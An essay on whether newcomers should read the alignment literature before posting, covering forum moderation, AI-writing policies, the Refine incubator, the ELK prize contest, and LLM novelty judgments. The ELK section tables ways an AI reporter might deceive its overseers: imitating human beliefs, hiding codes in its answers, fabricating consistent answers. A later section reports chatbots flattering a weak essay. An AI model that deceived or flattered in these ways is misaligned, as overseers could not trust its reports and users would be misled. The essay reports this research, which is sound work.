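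Writing before reading is one way to protect independent thinking. In *Should you familiarize yourself with the literature before writing an EA Forum post?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about posts on any subject, the original poster leans towards yes on posting without the background reading. They argue that working something out for yourself is a good way to understand it, and that the comments can then serve as a university discussion class. They had also noticed that highly creative people, such as Turing Award winners, often describe reinventing things from scratch.

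The writer's other argument was an analogy to bagging, a machine learning method in which developers train many simple models, each on a different sample of the data, and combine their answers. The combination often does better than one complex model trained on all the data. Similarly, many people who each know part of a subject might do better together than one person who has read it all.

Bagging works because the models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A later comment described a case where this fails, in which only a few people know that a heavy object is hollow, and one of them may guess its weight better than the whole crowd. For example, if the object looks like it weighs 100 kg but weighs 60, a thousand people who think it is solid might guess anything from 70 to 130, and their average would still be about 40 kg too high. One person who knows it is hollow and guesses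 50 is off by only 10. If Wentworth is even roughly right about how alike newcomers' ideas are, more posts from newcomers would often repeat the same mistake. Posts from people with unusual backgrounds would help more. Someone would also have to combine the posts, and on a forum that work falls to the readers.

The main reply in the EA Forum discussion was that most uninformed posts are not creative but "simply miss key considerations", and that a forum full of them would have an occasional new insight among many poor posts, so readers with little time would leave. The writer who opened the discussion answered that someone who has missed the known considerations could still notice a new one, so it might help to separate producing raw ideas from drawing conclusions. The critic accepted this in principle but thought that in practice a lack of knowledge usually hurts, even in academia, and that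 outsiders who make breakthroughs have normally studied the field they enter. Both sides relied on experience and anecdotes, and the critic added that somebody could study the question empirically.

Reading first doesn't guarantee a good post. One commenter had the impression that some LessWrong users who claim to have read much of the site's core material still write poor posts, while others who have read little contribute well.

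People often propose labelling a post with how confident its author is. One commenter doubted that this helps, because readers remember a claim and forget the warning. A reader who had studied misinformation cited an experiment on retracted facts. A detailed warning made people rely on those facts less but didn't stop them, and a general warning had even less effect. This is only indirect evidence about confidence labels, but it gives some reason not to treat a label as a substitute for checking.

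The participants proposed two compromises. The opening writer suggested writing the post, then reading the literature, then revising before publishing. That way, the author gets the benefit of thinking alone, and readers don't have to supply the missing background. A commenter suggested that the amount of reading should increase with the strength of the claim. A quick idea offered with little confidence needs hardly any. An author who puts many hours into a confident post should know the literature, and one who contradicts most experts should read them very closely and perhaps talk to one who disagrees.

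These compromises fit together well for alignment. A newcomer can spend an afternoon writing down a mechanism and the strongest objection they can think of, then search. If the search turns up an objection they missed, they learn something about their own reasoning that they would not have learned by reading first. But under the second compromise, claiming "I have solved alignment" requires about as much preparation as any claim could, while asking "Has anyone tried this?" requires almost none.

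### When moderators say no

Some newcomers struggle less with the reading than with getting anyone to engage with them. One described on the Effective Altruism Forum how LessWrong had turned down a post proposing a measure of alignment. According to this account, the newcomer was first told that the post was too simple and, after adding detail, that it was too complicated. A moderator then said they didn't read such posts closely enough to judge them fully and didn't expect to approve any version as a first post. The newcomer tried posting in an open thread and was banned.

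The newcomer saw this as gatekeeping that would leave the site's members talking only to each other, and asked for an explanation of any mistake in terms an outsider could follow. A reader of the account who had looked at the post said the post was scattered and very hard to follow. The newcomer thanked them for the honest feedback, and that one plain sentence from a stranger seems to have been more useful than several exchanges with the moderators. The account gives only one side of the story. The problem may have been the writing more than the idea, and checking for earlier proposals would not have fixed the writing.

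LessWrong's moderators say they want to avoid surprises of this kind. In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, they describe showing the standard grounds for rejection to new users writing a first submission, and sending a longer explanation for each ground that applies.

In 2025, another writer objected that a post can take hours to write, while a reader needs ten seconds to dismiss it and one more to vote it down. The writer proposed adding a very short note to the vote, such as a link to a recent post with the same ideas. Someone replied that authors earn credit for value, not effort, just as customers at a market don't care how long the food took to cook. That is fair as far as votes go, but it doesn't address the proposed note, which would take little time to write when a reader recognises the idea at once. When the reader only half recognises it, finding the link could take longer than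 reading the post.

### Two attempts to lower the barrier

In 2022, *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* let people ask about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) with little background and without first looking for the answer themselves. It suggested the question-list format partly to save people embarrassment, since anyone could be asking on somebody else's behalf. In such a thread, people who already know the literature do the searching, which works when a newcomer asks a question but not when they announce an answer.

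Refine was a research incubator that Adam Shimi ran at the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that the field needed far more approaches, that it was hard to enter, and that the available mentoring steered people towards a few existing directions. Refine therefore looked for resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking, and aimed to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas.

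A few weeks after the first group of five finished, Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on that aim in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own research, but it was not radically different from established work. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. However, the participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

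Recruitment caused some of the failure. Refine advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and the LessWrong community, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and Shimi said there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Refine was therefore a poor test of what real outsiders could do. Five people and a few weeks also provide very little evidence.

His other explanation counts more against having newcomers think before they read. Shimi thought the programme should have started with a broad tour of existing work and an early effort to find as many holes as possible in models of alignment. The participants eventually understood the problem deeply, but if they had understood it sooner, mentors could have spent less time translating their ideas and more time improving them. He also came to doubt the aim of training people to find new directions, because it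 leaves the next generation with the hard question of what to do. He had no plans for a second group.

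## How often ideas repeat, how well refutations last, and who bears the cost

Refine had only five participants, too few to show how often newcomers think alike. A contest from early 2022 is more informative because it received 197 proposed answers to the same question.

### A contest with 197 entries

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It described the goal roughly as getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it already knows the answers.

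In the centre's example, a camera watches a diamond on a pedestal, and an AI called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put up a screen that shows it still in place. The predictor's internal state may contain information about the theft even though the video looks normal. A second AI, the reporter, has access to that internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

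People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, an honest reporter gives the same answers as a "human simulator", which says whatever a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ when somebody has fooled the camera, which is when people most need the truth. Entrants had to propose a training method that favoured the honest reporter. The centre then looked for a case in which that method would still produce the human simulator.

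The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, or $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. Prizes went to proposals that seemed to survive the counterexamples listed so far, which didn't mean that the proposals worked. The table shows how the centre grouped the entries, about 90% of which fell into its main groups.

| Proposal | How it could fail | Best award |
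|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter when its answers help another AI | It hides a code for the other AI in its answers | Prize |
| Penalise big changes in the answers when the predictor's state barely changes | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change | Prize |
| Penalise the reporter for using too much of the predictor's state | Working out what a person would believe may take less of it than working out the truth | Prize |
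| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The shortest summary may be a description of what a person would believe | Prize |
| Use the reporter to change one fact inside the predictor, then see if its other answers make sense | The reporter detects the change and makes up answers to fit | Prize |
| Begin with a simple predictor and update the reporter in small steps | When the predictor learns a new way of predicting, a human simulator may be the easiest thing to add | Prize |
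| Let the predictor pass work to a model that reasons as people do | It invents a situation that gets useful calculations out of that model | Prize |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter picks at random among things a person would find possible | Honourable mention |
| Reject reporters that would help predict what people believe | A human simulator can be scrambled enough to pass | Honourable mention |
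| Train on the judgements of more and more careful people | The reporter imitates someone more careful who can still be fooled | None listed |
| Train in simulations where the truth is known | Nobody can build simulations realistic enough, and honesty may not carry over | None listed |
| Hide parts of the input | A human simulator can guess what is missing | None listed |
| Reward answers that help a person predict the video | A human simulator has already predicted the video and can fit its answers to it | None listed |
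| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | They may all be human simulators | None listed |
| Give the human judges AI assistants | The reporter imitates the assisted judges | None listed |
| Add sensors or protect them better | The centre wanted a method for cases where tampering succeeds | None listed |

Even among the winners, the list of prizes has 16 people or teams under the same strategy, which was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI. Many of them saw that the reporter could pass on a code through its choice of words, so they allowed only short answers and required the answers to be consistent with one another. The centre replied that the reporter could still hide a code in details that nothing else determines, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions would fix that example, but a suspected theft also leaves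 many relevant details undetermined.

The Alignment Research Center wrote that most entries explored approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much the entries would converge. This supports Wentworth's view that newcomers' ideas overlap, but it doesn't mean that 90% of the entries were repeat proposals, because the groups are broad and several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the centre. The centre may also have considered some approaches without publishing them, and no search would have found those.

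Entrants for the ELK prizes started with a long technical report that set out one narrow problem, the methods already tried and the objections to them, which ordinary newcomers don't have. The report may have made entries more alike by giving everyone the same starting point. It may also have kept out the simplest ideas, which someone without it would still propose. It didn't keep out all of them, because in the comments under the LessWrong version of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant working from the report described two rough ideas that the centre thought its existing counterexamples already covered.

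Reading also helped people find new ideas. One researcher who had won a prize for an earlier idea guessed, in a comment under *ELK first round contest winners*, that they would have been half as likely to think of it without a comment by Scott Viteri. They suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money, because half the idea's expected value had depended on both of them and they split that half evenly.

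### What happened to the commonest "bad idea"

Many entrants suggested giving the human judges AI assistants. This is a form of AI-assisted alignment, which Wentworth estimates is the usual first idea of newcomers from machine learning. The Alignment Research Center answered that it already had something stronger in mind, a reporter that imitates the end result of a long process in which AIs help people train better AIs. It accepted that such a reporter might be too slow or complex to win out over an honest one, or might be right about everything, but said that showing this would take a new argument. Its objection was that nobody had shown the idea would work, which is weaker than showing that it can't.

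By early 2026, researchers were using large language models (LLMs) to help run experiments. A LessWrong moderator was sure that LLMs had done much of the work for a recent empirical study on the site, and expected their share to grow. But the moderator didn't think LLMs could yet produce good alignment research on their own at a reasonable cost. A user replied that academics in other fields were already automating papers, and worried that LessWrong's rules on AI text would discourage people from trying the same with alignment.

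People still have to check the results. Coordinal tells the AI agents it uses for research to assume that a surprising result comes from a bug and to search the code until they find it. Someone at Coordinal said that this instruction was obviously not enough by itself. As Wentworth warned, a client who doesn't know the work could easily accept a result an expert would have questioned.

One of the 2022 claims has lasted much better than the other. The claim that AI-assisted alignment was not worth pursuing now looks wrong, at least for work that people can check. For example, if an LLM has written the code for an experiment, researchers can inspect the code and rerun it. The claim that the idea doesn't solve alignment still stands, because nobody has shown how people could reliably judge an AI's conceptual work. The 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* also predicted that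 this would be the difficult part.

A newcomer who gave up in 2022 on the whole topic of using AI to solve alignment, because a collection of objections listed it as a bad idea, would have missed a lot of useful work. Proposing today that AI should solve alignment is still a repeat, though. Any objection found during a check is worth recording, along with its date and exactly what it was against.

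### What moderators have to deal with

In spring 2023, LessWrong's moderators were rejecting about nine comments a day from new users, plus a few posts. Only two or three comments a day from fairly new users met their standard, which implies that they were rejecting roughly four in five.

By mid-2025, suspected LLM use had become the main reason for rejecting posts. LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from around that time shows ten rejected posts. Moderators rejected eight because an LLM had written them, had helped too much, or might have done so, and the other two because they were hard to evaluate. The moderators didn't cite a missing discussion of earlier work for any of the ten, but once they had spotted AI writing, they had little need to look for a second fault.

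In early 2026 a LessWrong user counted 507 accepted posts for February. The same user found only about 12 cases in six months where a moderator rejected something by hand for LLM writing, because software now made the vast majority of those rejections. The software saves moderators time, but it can be hard on authors. One said the site had rejected their post as AI-written when they had not used an LLM at all.

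Other sites have had similar trouble. SocArXiv, which hosts social science papers, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease the pressure on its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). The EA Forum (2026) had asked authors to say when they used AI. Some who had barely used it added unnecessary notices, while others posted low-effort AI text with a notice saying they had edited it substantially. In July the forum began labelling posts automatically, based on a detection program's score.

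Before chatbots, a long and orderly post was some evidence that its author had worked on it. Now anyone can produce one in minutes, and a reader may need much longer to find that it has little substance. LessWrong tells some rejected authors that it gets many AI essays every day and can't review them all thoroughly. It suggests they write a short post built around their strongest argument.

In its 2025 policy, LessWrong asked established users to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing. According to a note on the site, first-time writers may not submit any AI text. Under the policy that followed in early 2026, users have to put text that an LLM wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block. Software also rejects posts that score too high on AI detection, whoever wrote them. A new user whose post consists mostly of labelled blocks is unlikely to get it approved.

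LessWrong justifies the rule by saying that readers want to know what the author thinks. If a reader asks why the author is so confident in a sentence, "I didn't write that one" is a poor answer. One moderator cared more that people who post something are implicitly vouching that each statement in it is worth reading. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, objected that he dictates drafts, has an LLM tidy them and edits the result, so the rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and had scored zero on their detector. But they didn't trust people in general to judge this for themselves, because even experienced users often got it wrong.

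The policy still allows authors to use an LLM for research and light editing, as long as they write the text themselves. Newcomers can therefore use a chatbot to check whether their proposal has already been made and refuted.

### Asking a chatbot whether an idea is new

Chatbots often tell people what they seem to want to hear. In 2025 a LessWrong user gave three of them an essay the user called "crank-flavored", which argued that ageing is largely a defence against cancer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterful but only slightly novel, and OpenAI's GPT-5 rated its novelty as moderate. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2 out of 10 for novelty because biologists had studied the trade-off between ageing and cancer for decades, and only this answer would have given the author a reason to look up earlier work.

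LessWrong has a guide from September 2025 for people who believe they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot's help. It recommends these tests:

1. Give the idea to a different model, with its memory switched off and without saying whose idea it is. Decide beforehand how much weight its answer will get. Don't take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which may explain it away.
2. Turn the idea into a prediction that could fail, record the prediction publicly, and run the experiment.
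3. If the idea survives, write the shortest and clearest version possible and ask people for feedback.

Readers objected that plenty of good science begins without a hypothesis or an experiment. The guide's author agreed, but feared that people who had fooled themselves would use any exception as an excuse. One reader who recognised their own project in the guide felt crushed, half-convinced themselves that it didn't apply, and carried on. None of the experts this reader wrote to replied.

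Another reader suggested asking "Is there prior art here?" instead of "Is this novel?", and research on LLM judgements supports this. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, along with reviewers' ratings of their novelty. They gave seven models a test set of these ideas, with summaries of related work, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. No model identified any of the 15 test ideas that reviewers had rated as not novel at all. The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives the five ratings equal weight.

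GPT-5's explanations were much better than its ratings. They covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what already existed, but the model still tended to find something new in the idea. A newcomer can therefore learn a lot from a chatbot's comparison of an idea with earlier work while ignoring its verdict on novelty. But Schopf and Färber gave the model the earlier work, so their result doesn't show that a chatbot would have found it.

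Newer models did better, but their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on papers whose reviewers had clearly praised or disputed their originality. Asked whether each idea was novel, the best model scored 80.5 out of 100 and the worst 60.7. The researchers also showed the models pairs of ideas, one human and one AI-generated. When they removed a sentence saying that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs.

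Giving the models related papers helped little and sometimes made their judgments worse. One model correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, then decided it wasn't after seeing a separate paper on each. In another case, a model first recognised an idea as a mix of known parts, but called it novel when the papers it received didn't contain the same mix. A stronger model with unlimited web searches scored 11 points below the best ordinary model and cost ten times as much. Models released since then may do better. For now, a newcomer should ask a chatbot for the closest earlier papers and the terms their authors use, then read the papers.

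### An illustrative sum

The figures in this example are invented, except for the 75%, which comes from Wentworth's guess. Suppose a check takes an author 3 hours, and that without one, 40 readers would each spend 10 minutes on the post. If 75% of ideas are repeats, and a check catches 80% of those and stops their authors from posting, it saves readers 4 hours on average (0.75 × 0.8 × 400 minutes). If 30% are repeats, it saves them 1.6 hours.

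Suppose that requiring a check deters one in ten authors who have a new idea, and that each new idea is worth 100 hours of other people's time. At the 75% repeat rate, a quarter of authors have a new idea, so the loss is 0.25 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.5 hours per author.

| Hours per author | 75% repeats | 30% repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' time saved | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Author's time spent checking | −3.0 | −3.0 |
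| Total without deterrence | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| New ideas lost | −2.5 | −7.0 |
| Total with deterrence | −1.5 | −8.4 |

At the 75% rate, the requirement breaks even if it deters 4% of the authors with new ideas. Nobody knows the real figure.

The total also depends on who would have read the post. If a moderator would have rejected every repeat after 10 minutes, the check saves 6 minutes on average instead of 4 hours. Authors who check before writing can also save their own time. If a post takes 5 hours to write, dropping the 60% that a check catches saves 3 hours on average, which makes up for the time spent checking, but an author whose chatbot writes the post in five minutes saves almost no time.
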